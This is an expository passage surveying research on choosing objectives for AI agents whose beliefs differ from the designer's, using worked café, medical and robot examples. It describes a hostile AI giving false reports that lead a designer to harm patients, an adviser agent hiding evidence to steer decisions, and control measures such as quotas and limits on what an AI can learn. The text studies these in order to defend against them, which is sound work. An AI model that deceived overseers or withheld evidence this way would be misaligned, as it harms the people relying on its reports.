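Autor and colleagues' main example is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, where missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm. Engineers often build this into training by penalising errors on pneumonia cases more heavily. Autor and colleagues did so with a weight of 99 to 1. They compared this with training the network on an unweighted loss and applying the weights afterwards, which means multiplying each predicted probability by the weight for its class and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

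They tested both methods on chest X-rays with a deep neural network, and on the CIFAR collections of everyday images with a vision transformer. In each test they gave one class the extra weight and trained five networks by each method. They scored the predictions by the weighted loss (lower is better) and the resulting classifications by the designer's utility (higher is better).

| Class with the extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, weights applied afterwards |
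|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

In every test, the networks trained on the weighted loss did worse on that loss than the neutral networks did. For every class in the table except lung infiltration, the worst of the five neutral networks beat the best of the five weighted ones. The differences in utility are smaller, because a better probability helps the designer only if it changes the classification. For two of the lung and heart conditions, the difference is zero to three decimal places.

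Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks, learning what an image shows and choosing what to report about it. The weights give the right incentive for choosing what to report. Under the weighted loss, a network that assigns pneumonia a 10% probability should report 92%, while probabilities of 50% and 90% should lead to reports of 99% and 99.9%. But the last two reports are almost identical, so the network gains little by learning to tell such cases apart. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, and over much of the range, better knowledge barely reduces the weighted loss.

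Although doubling the scores worked in the café, raising all the weights together doesn't solve this, because engineers would offset the larger weights by training in smaller steps. Autor and colleagues also note that the weighted loss rewards learning more strongly at extreme probabilities, so weighted training might do better on problems where early learning is very easy.

A rival, statistical explanation is that an unweighted estimate is more precise than a weighted one when all observations are equally noisy. Autor and colleagues reply that, if this were the reason, the neutral network should also win without any adjustment to its predictions, but it loses badly. Their reply isn't conclusive, because unadjusted predictions ignore the 99 to 1 costs and would score badly however precise they were. Only 0.3% of the training images show pneumonia, but the extra weight makes them count for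 about 23% of the total, so the weighted network's training depends heavily on a few images. A perfect learner would do equally well by either method. The experiments show that real networks fall further short of this ideal under weighted training, but they don't establish why.

The evidence comes from networks that sort images into classes. Autor and colleagues leave out tasks in which the system interacts with its surroundings or makes a series of decisions, so their results don't cover most of what people mean by an AI agent. They also note that earlier work on problems with only two classes found little difference between the methods. Their remedy needs a system that produces probabilities before anyone acts on them. A designer could build the café agent that way, by training a forecaster on past days with a neutral score and then choosing orders using the owner's table of profits. An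 agent that learns to act directly from rewards may have no separate forecasting stage after which the designer could make this adjustment.

### An adviser who has to persuade

So far, the agent has acted on what it found. Suppose instead that it reports to the owner and she decides. *Optimally Biased Expertise* finds that this need not change anything, because an owner who hears only a recommendation is willing to follow it, even though her beliefs differ from the agent's. That result relies on actions being simply right or wrong. When an action can be wrong by degrees, the owner will want to adjust the recommendation, which changes the agent's reasons for gathering evidence.

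Che and Kartik study this case in *Opinions as Incentives* (2009). In the café example, the owner decides how many loaves to order, and her loss is the square of the difference between her order and demand, both measured in dozens above or below her usual order. The adviser wants to minimise the same loss. Both treat demand as normally distributed with variance σ₀², but the owner expects it to be 0 and the adviser expects µ. By working harder, the adviser raises its chance of finding evidence s, which equals demand plus random error with variance σ₁². It can hide the evidence but can't fake it.

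After seeing the evidence, each revises their estimate to a weighted average of s and their prior expectation, with weight ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²) on the evidence. They still disagree by B = (1 − ρ)µ. Write σ̃² for the variance that remains, and d for the order she places if the adviser reports nothing. The adviser's expected gain from finding evidence is then at least

(σ₀² − σ̃²) + (µ² − B²) + (d² − 2dµ)

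The first bracket is the value of knowing more about demand, which doesn't depend on µ. The second is the motive to persuade. The adviser thinks her order is off by µ and expects evidence to reduce the disagreement to B. The third comes from how she responds when the adviser reports nothing. She knows it might be hiding evidence against its own view, so she moves her order away from that view, and the adviser works harder to avoid this.

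For example, let both variances be 1, so that ρ is one half, and let the adviser expect demand to be 12 above normal. Suppose she thinks it has an even chance of finding evidence. A like-minded adviser would gain 0.5 from finding some. This adviser gains 0.5 from knowing more, 0.75 from persuasion and at least 0.3 from avoiding suspicion, so it has about three times as strong an incentive to look.

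But the adviser won't always share what it finds. If the evidence points to demand a dozen below normal, the adviser's own estimate becomes 0. She would order 0.5 dozen fewer than usual if she saw the evidence, but only about 0.15 dozen fewer if she didn't. The adviser keeps quiet because that brings her order closer to its own estimate. It hides any evidence that points to demand between about 2.3 and 0.3 dozen below normal. In general, the range it hides has width 2(1 − ρ)|µ|/ρ.

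Che and Kartik prove both sides of this trade-off. The adviser's effort rises with the size of the disagreement, |µ|. If effort were fixed, the owner would do best with µ = 0, since only a like-minded adviser reveals everything. When effort can vary, some disagreement is always better for her than none, because at small µ the extra effort helps her more than the hidden evidence harms her. The theorem doesn't give the best size of disagreement, which depends on how burdensome effort is for the adviser.

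Letting the agent act for itself removes the benefit, because it no longer has anyone to persuade. In the example, its gain from evidence falls to 0.5, whatever it expects demand to be. This is consistent with *Optimally Biased Expertise*, in which an agent with a different prior can work harder even though it acts alone. That agent gathers more evidence because it is less certain than the principal, whereas Che and Kartik's adviser is as certain as the owner but expects a different level of demand.

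A change of utility function also can't fully replace a difference of opinion here. Suppose an adviser shares the owner's beliefs but wants her to order b dozen more than demand. It doesn't expect the evidence to move her in its favour, so it has no motive to persuade. It still looks for evidence to avoid suspicion, but it also hides evidence. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, a small preference of this kind makes the decision maker worse off.

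A difference in opinion and a difference in objective work well together if they push the adviser's preferred order in opposite directions. The designer can give an adviser with a different opinion an objective that aims for (1 − ρ)µ less than demand, which is half a dozen less in the example. After any piece of evidence, the adviser then wants exactly the order she would place, so it has no reason to hide what it finds. Before it finds evidence, it still thinks her order is too small, so its gain from finding evidence is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a like-minded adviser. To write this objective, she has to know what the adviser expects and how much weight it will give to the evidence.

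## What should a designer do who is unsure how the agent will respond?

The belief-weighted utility depends on the agent's prior, which the designer often knows only roughly. Even a small error can leave her worse off, because the agent's response changes in jumps. In the act-or-pass problem, a loss of 18 gives her 0.2 per decision if the agent's prior is 0.986, but −0.5 if it is 0.987, because the agent then acts on bad signals too.

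### Two possible priors

Suppose the designer thinks the agent's prior is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.99. The belief-weighted loss is 18 if the prior is 0.9 and 198 if it is 0.99. The table shows her value per decision for every loss she could write, with the gain fixed at 1.

| Loss in the objective | If the agent's prior is 0.9 | If the agent's prior is 0.99 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
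| 2.25 to 24.75 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| 24.75 to 36 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 36 to 396 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Above 396 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the loss to 18 gives an average value of −0.15, because the more optimistic agent then acts every time. Setting it to 198 gives an average of 0.1, because the less optimistic agent then never acts. Setting it to 30 gives the first-best value with both agents, even though 30 is not the belief-weighted loss for either.

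This works because the signal is strong enough for one loss to suit agents with different prior odds. An agent with prior odds of o acts only when the signal is good, as long as the loss is between o/4 and 4o. One loss can therefore suit two agents if their odds differ by a factor of less than 16. Here the odds are 9 and 99, which differ by a factor of 11. If the signal were right only 70% of the time, the factor would have to be below about 5.4, and no single loss would suit both agents.

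### Averages and worst cases

Write W_Q(v) for the designer's value when the agent's beliefs are Q. If she can give a probability to each Q the agent might have, she can choose the objective with the highest average value:

Σ Pr(Q) × W_Q(v)

If she can only list the possibilities, she can choose the objective whose lowest W_Q(v) is as high as possible.

Both rules select a loss between 24.75 and 36 in the example above. They can lead to different choices when the possible priors are further apart, such as 0.9 and 0.999.

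| Loss in the objective | If the agent's prior is 0.9 | If the agent's prior is 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 to 36 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 36 to 249.75 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 249.75 to 3,996 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Above 3,996 | 0 | 0 |

No single loss now earns her 0.2 from both agents. Under the averaging rule, the designer should choose a loss between 2.25 and 36 only if she is more than 78% sure that the prior is 0.9. She needs to be this sure because a loss that is too low can leave her 0.7 worse off, while one that is too high leaves her only 0.2 worse off.

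The designer should not correct for the average of the two priors, because either of the two exact corrections would do better. The average is 0.9495, which gives a belief-weighted loss of about 38. With that loss, the less optimistic agent never acts and the more optimistic one always does, so if the two priors are equally likely, she expects −0.25.

The worst-case rule selects any loss above 249.75, since this guarantees the designer at least 0. It doesn't distinguish a loss of 1,000, which might earn her 0.2, from a loss of a million, which will earn her nothing, so she needs a second rule to choose between them. It also gives the same answer no matter how unlikely the prior of 0.999 is. If she applied it to every conceivable prior, she would have to make the agent pass whatever it believed.

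### Asking the agent

If the agent's prior is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.999, the best single objective earns the designer 0.1 on average. She would earn 0.2 if she knew which prior the agent had, so she has a reason to ask before choosing the objective.

Suppose the designer promises to install a loss of 18 if the agent reports a prior of 0.9, and a loss of 1,998 if it reports 0.999. An agent that wants a high score will report 0.9 whichever of the two priors it holds. If its prior is 0.999, it expects to score 0.98 under the lower loss by acting every time, but only 0.40 under the higher one.

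The designer can give the agent a reason to report its prior honestly by attaching a side bet to the higher report. An agent that reports 0.999 gains an extra point in the good state and loses an extra 100 in the bad state. An agent with a prior of 0.999 values this bet at about 0.9, which is enough to make it report truthfully. An agent with a prior of 0.9 values it at −9.1, so it reports 0.9. The bet applies equally whether the agent acts or passes, so it doesn't affect that later choice. It also uses none of the designer's resources, since she settles it in points. The scheme requires an agent that cares only about its score and can't influence the state, and the designer must be able to observe the state even when the agent passes.

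In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study a harder version in which the agent also has preferences and abilities that the designer doesn't know. As with the belief-weighted utility, the agent may disagree with her about how likely each state is, but they must agree about how the signal depends on the state. The designer's rewards depend on a report the agent makes before it sees its signal and acts. The rewards must deter the agent from lying in its report and then choosing an action that takes advantage of the lie.

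Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. In one of their examples, the designer tests an agent of unknown ability and bias, then decides which actions to permit. If abler agents are less biased, she can do as well as if she had known the agent's ability and bias from the start. If abler agents are more biased, she can do no better than to permit the same actions whatever the test result. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the approach to agents whose private beliefs change over time.

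### Learning the response by trial

The designer can also try out objectives and watch what the agent does, without learning its prior. In the act-or-pass problem, she should start with a very high loss and repeatedly divide it by ten until the agent begins to act on good signals alone. Before then, the agent passes on everything, so she loses nothing. Dividing by ten can't skip the useful range, because the highest loss in that range is 16 times the lowest. If she started at the true loss of 2 and worked upwards, an optimistic agent would act on every offer at first, and she would lose 0.5 per decision.

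*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* automates such a search for two language models. A solver writes a program or declines the problem, and an auditor either writes a test meant to expose a bug or declines. The designer's values are 1 for a correct program that the auditor doesn't flag, 0.5 for a wrong one that it catches, 0.1 if the solver declines, −0.3 for a correct program that the auditor flags, and −1 for an error it misses. A controller program chooses among eight sets of rewards, called profiles, in repeated rounds:

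1. The controller picks a profile.
2. The solver trains under that profile for 75 steps, and then the auditor does the same.
3. The controller tests both models on problems outside the training set and scores the results by the designer's values.
4. It updates its estimate for the profile and picks again. The models continue from where they left off.

The controller picks a profile by Thompson sampling. It draws a random score for each profile, centred on that profile's average result so far, and uses the profile with the highest score. The scores vary more for profiles with little recent evidence, so the controller keeps trying them. It also gives less weight to older results, because the models change as they train.

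The experiment used a coding model with 7 billion parameters and ran for 80 rounds. At the start, the solver gave wrong answers to 61.9% of test problems. With the adaptive rewards, this fell to 28.6%. It stayed near 60% in the comparison runs, which kept one profile throughout or trained the solver alone.

On 400 problems from a different benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with adaptive rewards gave wrong answers 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with fixed rewards of 0 and 1. But the adaptive solver also solved fewer problems, and the designer's value was lower than with the original, untrained models. The adaptive solver declined many more problems, and the designer values declining less than a wrong answer that the auditor catches. It chose sensibly which problems to decline. When the experimenters forced it to answer, it failed 99% of the problems it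 would have declined, compared with 85% of all the problems.

The controller's final estimates for the eight profiles ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, so the search did not identify a best profile. The default profile came third, yet the run that used it throughout ended with a negative value. In that run the auditor almost stopped flagging programs, because the default rewards gave it little reason to check once the solver improved. The benefit may therefore have come from switching between profiles. Chance may also explain part of it, since the paper reports only one training run for each method.

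The designer's problem is harder here than in the café because the value of a profile depends on what the models have already learned. W(v) is no longer a fixed number that she can estimate more precisely with each trial. Changing the rewards less often seemed to help. The models ended with a higher value when there were half as many rounds, each twice as long, though this too was a single run.

A designer who learns by trial doesn't have to predict how the agent will respond, but she has to be able to recognise a good result. Programming suits this method because tests can show whether an answer is right, and a wrong answer during training does little harm. The designer also has to assume that an agent which performs well in trials will behave the same way afterwards.

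### Letting the agent allow for the designer's mistakes

A designer may correctly predict how the agent will respond in every situation she has thought of and still be surprised by what it does in a new one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that the agent treat its objective as evidence of what she wants, taking into account that she wrote it with particular situations in mind.

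"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and she leaves lava out of the stated reward because she hasn't thought of it. A robot that maximises this reward may later drive straight through lava.

1. It works out how it would behave on Alice's test maps if it maximised the reward she wrote.
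2. For each reward function she might really have in mind, it works out how likely she would have been to write this one. It assumes that the probability of her writing a given reward is proportional to e^(β × the true value of the behaviour it produces on the test maps). A higher β means that she makes fewer mistakes.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to turn these figures into probabilities for her true reward function.
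4. On a new map, it considers a sample of the likely reward functions and picks the plan whose worst result across the sample is best.

Suppose Alice could write only two reward functions. The first sends the robot along a dirt path and the second sends it across the grass. If the dirt path is worth 2 points more to her and β is 1, she writes the first function with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If the grass is worth 2 points more, she writes the first function with probability 12%. A robot that initially considers these two cases equally likely and then receives the first function is therefore 88% sure that she prefers the dirt path.

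The test maps had no lava, so the robot can't learn anything about lava from her choice. Suppose the robot thinks crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 to her. The direct route crosses the lava and takes 4 steps, the detour takes 8, and each step subtracts 1 point.

| Route | If lava is worth −10 | If lava is worth 0 | If lava is worth +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
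| Through the lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around the lava | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximised its average reward over the possible reward functions would still cross the lava, while one that followed the worst-case rule would go around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over reward functions is the same as being certain of the average one, so the uncertainty has no effect.

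"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on small simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. In one version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava, which Alice had had no reason to think about. In another, two sensors always agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other as a target. In both versions, the inference helped the robot avoid squares that a literal robot entered.

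In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator and saw each square only as 50 numbers. The method still worked well when Alice's reward was a direct function of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the robot then also had to allow for errors in the labels.

A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot to do better if it used its uncertainty to decide what to ask Alice. Their robot also had to solve a planning problem for each reward function it considered, which limited the method to simple worlds. They assumed that Alice's mistakes were random, but a designer who forgets lava once may well forget it every time.

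An agent that wrongly assumes the designer shares its beliefs can also misjudge her true objective. Suppose the act-or-pass agent with the 0.9 prior receives a loss of 18 and tries to infer the designer's true loss. If it assumes that she shares its prior and chose well, it will conclude that her true loss is between 2.25 and 36, because those are the losses for which it believes acting on good signals alone is best. Her true loss is 2. If the agent knew that her prior was 0.5, it would infer a range of 0.25 to 4, which includes 2. The error does no harm on the original task, where every loss between 2.25 and 36 leads to the behaviour she wants. But on a new task where they agreed that the odds were 3 to 1, she would want the agent to act, and a cautious agent would pass.

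### Limiting how often the agent acts

The designer can also restrict the agent's choices instead of changing its objective. Suppose she has a hundred offers to decide on at once. She gives the act-or-pass agent a faithful copy of her utility function and requires it to act on exactly fifty. Whether the agent is optimistic or pessimistic, it prefers offers with good signals, so it chooses those first. She expects about half the signals to be good, so she gets close to the full 0.2 per decision whether the agent's prior is 0.9 or 0.999. She needs to know how often good signals occur, but not the agent's prior.

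A quota protects the designer less if the agent has the wrong objective. If the agent deliberately filled the quota with bad signals, she would lose 0.7 per decision.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who can't tell whether her AI shares her aims or wants the opposite. She must decide which patients to give a treatment that is worth +1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't. She knows how often the treatment works overall, but not how patients' attributes predict success. In the first version of the model, she chooses which attributes to show the AI. The AI then reports how those attributes relate to success, and she treats every group whose reported chance of success is at least one half.

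Suppose the treatment works for 40% of patients, and the designer shows the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who benefit. If the AI reports this honestly, she treats only that group and earns an average of 0.4 per patient. But a hostile AI could report that the treatment never works in the smaller group and works two-thirds of the time in the larger one. This matches the overall rate of 40%, so she can't detect the lie. She then treats everyone in the larger group, where the treatment helps nobody, and averages −0.6 per patient.

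The designer can limit the damage by showing the AI only attributes that pick out rare groups. If the treatment works for 25% of patients and the attribute separates 1% of them from the other 99%, the AI can mislead her only about the 1%. To persuade her to treat the larger group, it would have to claim a success rate of at least 50% for that group, which would contradict the overall rate of 25%. This protection fails if the treatment works for half of all patients, because the AI can then persuade her to treat the 99%.

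### Limiting what the agent can learn

In the revised *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the AI choose which patients to treat but have the designer fix how many. In the example with a 40% success rate, treating exactly 40% of patients improves the worst case from −0.6 to −0.4 and leaves the best case at 0.4. More generally, they show that fixing the number is at least as good for the designer as acting on the AI's report.

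With the quota alone, if the AI's information is unrestricted, every point the designer could gain from a friendly AI exposes her to losing a point from a hostile one. To improve this tradeoff, she has to limit how much the AI can learn about who will benefit.

In the main example, the treatment works for 4/9 of patients, and the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best. She can restrict the AI to attributes that never identify a group with a success rate below some floor. The table pairs each floor with the number of treatments that lets a friendly AI do the most good.

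| Lowest success rate the AI can identify | Share of patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | 0.444 | −0.444 | −0.111 |
| 20% | 30.6% | 0.306 | −0.183 | 0 |
| 33.3% | 16.7% | 0.167 | −0.056 | 0.028 |
| 40% | 7.4% | 0.074 | −0.015 | 0.019 |
| 44.4% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best floor is one third. With that floor, the AI's information at best identifies a sixth of the patients, all of whom benefit from treatment, and does not distinguish among the rest, whose success rate is one third. A friendly AI treats the identified sixth, while a hostile AI treats the same number of the other patients, a third of whom still benefit.

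The designer should not also impose a ceiling on the success rates of the groups the AI can identify. If the AI could identify only groups with success rates between one third and two thirds, the treatment rate would double to a third of all patients. The best case would be 0.111, the worst case −0.111 and the weighted value −0.028, which is worse than not using the AI. When a treatment is unlikely to help, the AI should be free to find patients who will certainly benefit, but not patients who will certainly be harmed. When a treatment is likely to help, the advice reverses, because the designer would otherwise treat everybody and wants the AI to find the exceptions.

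Fudenberg and Liang also find that a designer should be most willing to use the AI for groups whose success rate is close to one half. If the success rates in three age groups are 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, a designer who becomes more cautious would stop using the AI first for the group with 1/10, then for the group with 7/10. For groups near one half, she can raise the floor close to the point where a mistaken treatment does little harm on average.

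In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the designer is uncertain about the AI's aims, and the AI knows the true success rates. But the worst case covers every way of filling the quota, so it also covers a well-meaning AI with mistaken beliefs. The hardest condition to meet is the limit on how much the attributes could reveal about success. The designer has to be sure of this limit without knowing how the attributes relate to success. That is difficult with a medical image, for example, because an AI might find patterns in it that nobody has noticed. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how she could derive such limits from real attributes.

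### What the designer has to know

| Approach | What she needs to know | What she can leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | The agent's possible priors and how likely each is | Which prior it has |
| Best worst case | The agent's possible priors | How likely each is |
| Asking the agent | What the agent cares about, and the state afterwards | Its prior |
| Search by trial | How to score results, and that trials resemble later use | Why the agent responds as it does |
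| Inverse reward design | Which situations she had in mind, so that the agent can know them too | Situations she didn't foresee |
| Quotas and limited information | Average success rates and how much the inputs could reveal | The agent's aims and beliefs |

Quotas combined with limited information require the least trust in the agent but give up the most benefit. In the example with a success rate of 4/9, a designer who knew the AI was friendly could earn up to 0.444 per patient, while the cautious design earns her at most 0.167 even if the AI is friendly. A designer who is sure of the agent's aims and unsure only of its prior can usually keep more of the benefit by choosing a loss that suits several priors or by testing the agent. Averaging and the worst-case rule protect her only against priors on her list, so they don't help if she is confident in a single prior that is wrong.

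## How far is an objective that looks acceptable from the best one?

A designer will probably try a few objectives and keep one that seems good enough, rather than work out W(v) for every objective she could write. She might judge an objective good enough because it resembles her own utility function, because it would produce good behaviour from the agent she has in mind, or because it leaves her better off than having no agent. An objective can pass any of these tests and still leave her much worse off than the best available one would.

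Suppose the designer who had to write a single loss for two kinds of offer doesn't know that the agent is too optimistic about one kind and too pessimistic about the other. She imagines an agent that shares her beliefs. That imaginary agent would act only after good signals, as she wants, for any loss between 0.25 and 4.

| Loss in the objective | Resembles her own? | Works with the agent she imagines? | Beats no agent? | Designer's value |
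|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | Yes | No | −0.15 |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No | −0.25 |
| 3 | Roughly | Yes | Yes | 0.1 |
| 10 | No | No | Yes | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | No | No | No, equals it | 0 |

The designer's own utility function has the lowest value in the table. No available objective does better than a loss of 10, but that loss looks wrong to her because the agent she imagines would turn down every offer.

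Every objective here that beats having no agent is also the best available, but only because the mix of offers is even. If the agent liked only one offer in ten, objectives with losses of 10 and 0.1 would both beat having no agent, but the first would earn the designer 0.02 per decision and the second 0.13.

### Two parts of the shortfall

Write v* for the best available objective. The gap between the first-best value and what the designer gets from her chosen objective v has two parts:

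first-best value − W(v) = [first-best value − W(v*)] + [W(v*) − W(v)]

The first bracket is the shortfall caused by the limits on V, the set of objectives she can write, and the second is the shortfall caused by a poor choice within V. With two kinds of offer, the first-best value is 0.2 and W(v*) is 0.1. A designer who gives the agent a faithful copy gets −0.25, which is 0.45 below the first-best value. The limits on V account for 0.1 of that shortfall, and her choice accounts for the other 0.35.

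A better search can recover the 0.35, but to recover the 0.1 the designer would have to extend V, for instance by finding a way to set a separate loss for each kind of offer. Sometimes even extending V isn't enough. In the example with three signals, V contained every utility function and W(v*) still fell 0.1 short.

### A robot that makes the wrong tea

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) studies people who choose an objective based on mistaken beliefs about the agent. In its main example, a woman asks her household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones left at the bottom of the cupboard. She wanted good leaves but didn't say so, perhaps because it never occurred to her that the robot might use the poor ones.

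A stated goal is called misaligned with the true one if the robot has some plan that achieves the stated goal but not the true one. Asking the person whether she wants anything else may not help, because people don't mention what they take for granted. For example, someone asking for tea would never think to specify that it should contain water.

Suppose she also describes how she expects the robot to do the job. It should fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can't follow her plan, but it can use the plan to learn what she wants. If it knows what she believes about it, it can simulate the plan as she imagines it and examine the final state, in which the tea is made with good leaves and the robot has used a ladder. Her true goal must consist of some of the facts in that state.

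1. If it can bring about the whole final state, it does so without asking anything.
2. Otherwise, it estimates how likely each fact is to be part of her goal. It finds the shortest plan that she would think achieves both the stated goal and that fact. The closer this plan is in length to the one she gave, the more likely the fact. Good leaves score highly, because wanting them would explain why she bothered with a ladder.
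3. It asks her about the facts one at a time, starting with those whose answers would do most to settle whether it can achieve her goal.
4. It stops if she insists on something it can't do, or when it finds a plan that achieves everything she has confirmed and everything it hasn't yet asked about.

Once she says she doesn't care about the ladder, the robot can achieve the rest. Over ten runs, it asked an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible 8.

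Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried the method on 25 problems from planning competitions, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They deleted one item from each goal, and they deleted some of the conditions and side effects of actions from the person's picture of the task. In 13 problems, the agent asked no questions because it could produce everything the person expected. In the other 12, where it couldn't, it asked about 63% of the facts it could have asked about. In the block-stacking problems, where there were at most eight such facts, it asked about nearly all of them.

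### When no objective works in both models

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to reward functions. It represents a person's expectations as limits on how often the agent visits certain states, such as never entering a flower bed. A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy she thinks the agent might follow under it would meet all her expectations, given how she believes the world works. A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the agent's model breaks an expectation. Like W(v), this definition depends on the worst of the agent's best responses.

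Their first theorem is that there may be no reward function that satisfies the supervisor's expectations in both her model and the agent's. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward function she thinks is right makes the agent press the switch she believes is safe, which leads to the unsafe state. She would reject any reward function that made the agent press the correct switch.

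This example depends on the agent being unable to act once it has reached either state. In the formal setup, rewards go to actions, so the agent's only reward is for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward the agent for reaching the safe state, whichever switch led there, the same reward function would work in both models.

The act-or-pass problem gives an example without this weakness. Suppose the designer thinks the agent shares her prior of 0.5, but its prior is 0.99. With the gain fixed at 1, she will approve only a loss between 0.25 and 4, but the agent acts only after good signals if the loss is between 24.75 and 396. No utility function meets both conditions, although a loss of 198 would give her the full first-best value. The theorem is therefore about what a designer who is mistaken about the agent would approve, which can be much narrower than what she could achieve.

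Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to look for the person's one true reward function, as inverse reward design does. They want the agent to recover her expectations instead, since those stay the same whichever model is right. In the act-or-pass problem, though, the designer does have a true utility function, u. She can't recognise the v that would serve u best until she corrects her beliefs about the agent.

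### Working back from the reward to the expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan turn this into an algorithm for when a person wants the agent to reach some states and completely avoid others. It needs the person's reward function and a model of her beliefs.

The agent starts by finding the policies that would be optimal if the designer's beliefs were true. She might want the agent to avoid any state that none of these policies visits, and to reach any state that all of them visit. The resulting lists include everything she cares about, but also states she doesn't care about. The agent can't infer her wishes from the rewards alone, because people also use rewards as hints about how to do a task, and they may assign no reward to things they consider impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

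The agent then uses its own model to look for a policy that visits every state on one list and avoids every state on the other. If it can't find one, it looks for the policy that comes closest and asks the person about the states where that policy fails. If she doesn't care about a state, the agent removes it from the list and tries again.

They tested this on five kinds of grid world, such as mazes and rooms joined by doors, with a simulated user whose beliefs about the grid were slightly wrong. The average number of questions the agent asked ranged from 1.4, in a grid of 25 squares, to about 14, in a grid of 121. The agent never broke an expectation, while a simplified version of inverse reward design, using the same lists, broke between 0.9 and 6 on average. An older method that also asks questions couldn't solve any of the problems within 30 minutes, while the new one took less than four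 minutes on the slowest set.

The comparison with inverse reward design mainly measures the benefit of asking the user questions, because only the new method could ask them and the simulated user always answered correctly. The guarantee against broken expectations also requires a correct model of what the person believes. A policy can meet every expectation without being the best one. For example, a robot that avoids the forbidden squares breaks no expectation even if it takes ten times as long as necessary to reach its goal.

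Related work studies the same mismatch in other settings. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) looks for subgoals that a person leaves unstated because she and the agent understand the task differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers people who evaluate an AI's work. An evaluator who overlooks a security flaw in a program can give feedback that fits a reward function favouring such flaws. A learner using that feedback can sometimes still infer the correct reward function if it knows what the evaluator believes she has seen.

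An agent could also try to correct the person's beliefs about it. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that tracks its teacher's mistaken beliefs about it and adapts its feedback to them. In a study with human teachers, this made their teaching significantly more informative. A designer whose beliefs about the agent became more accurate in this way could go back to judging objectives by imagining what the agent would do.

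### The same shortfall can be harmless or disastrous

Researchers often report how far an agent falls below the best possible result. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues object that this figure can be the same for a modest success and a disaster. Suppose two people each ask an agent to help build a city. The best possible value is 100 in both projects and both agents achieve 60, so both fall short by 40.

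| | New city | Established city |
|---|---|---|
| Best-case value | 100 | 100 |
| Value achieved | 60 | 60 |
| Baseline value | 50 | 90 |
| Orthogonal value | 40 | 40 |

Both agents fall 40 short of the best case. But the first leaves its designer 10 above the baseline value, while the second leaves its designer 30 below it.

The baseline alone doesn't show how serious the harm is, because even a robot that only knocks over a vase leaves its owner below it. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a lower reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the designer's expected return when the course of the world has nothing to do with what she wants. Formally, the sequence of states is statistically independent of her reward function and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

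This value is usually far below the baseline, because the world without an agent already suits people well. They have been improving it for a long time and will continue to. Evolution has also adapted people to the world. For example, they need oxygen and live where there is plenty of it.

For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if it is no higher than

η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

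In the established city, the agent has lost 30 of the 50 points between the baseline and the orthogonal value, so its performance is 0.6-catastrophic. The definition applies only when the baseline is above the orthogonal value.

The worst-case value would be a poor substitute for the orthogonal value. It corresponds to an agent that knows what the designer wants and aims for the opposite, whereas people usually worry about an agent that does great damage while pursuing something else. If the worst case in the established city were −1,000, an agent that reduced the city to its orthogonal value would still be 95% of the way from the worst case to the best.

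### Calculating the orthogonal value

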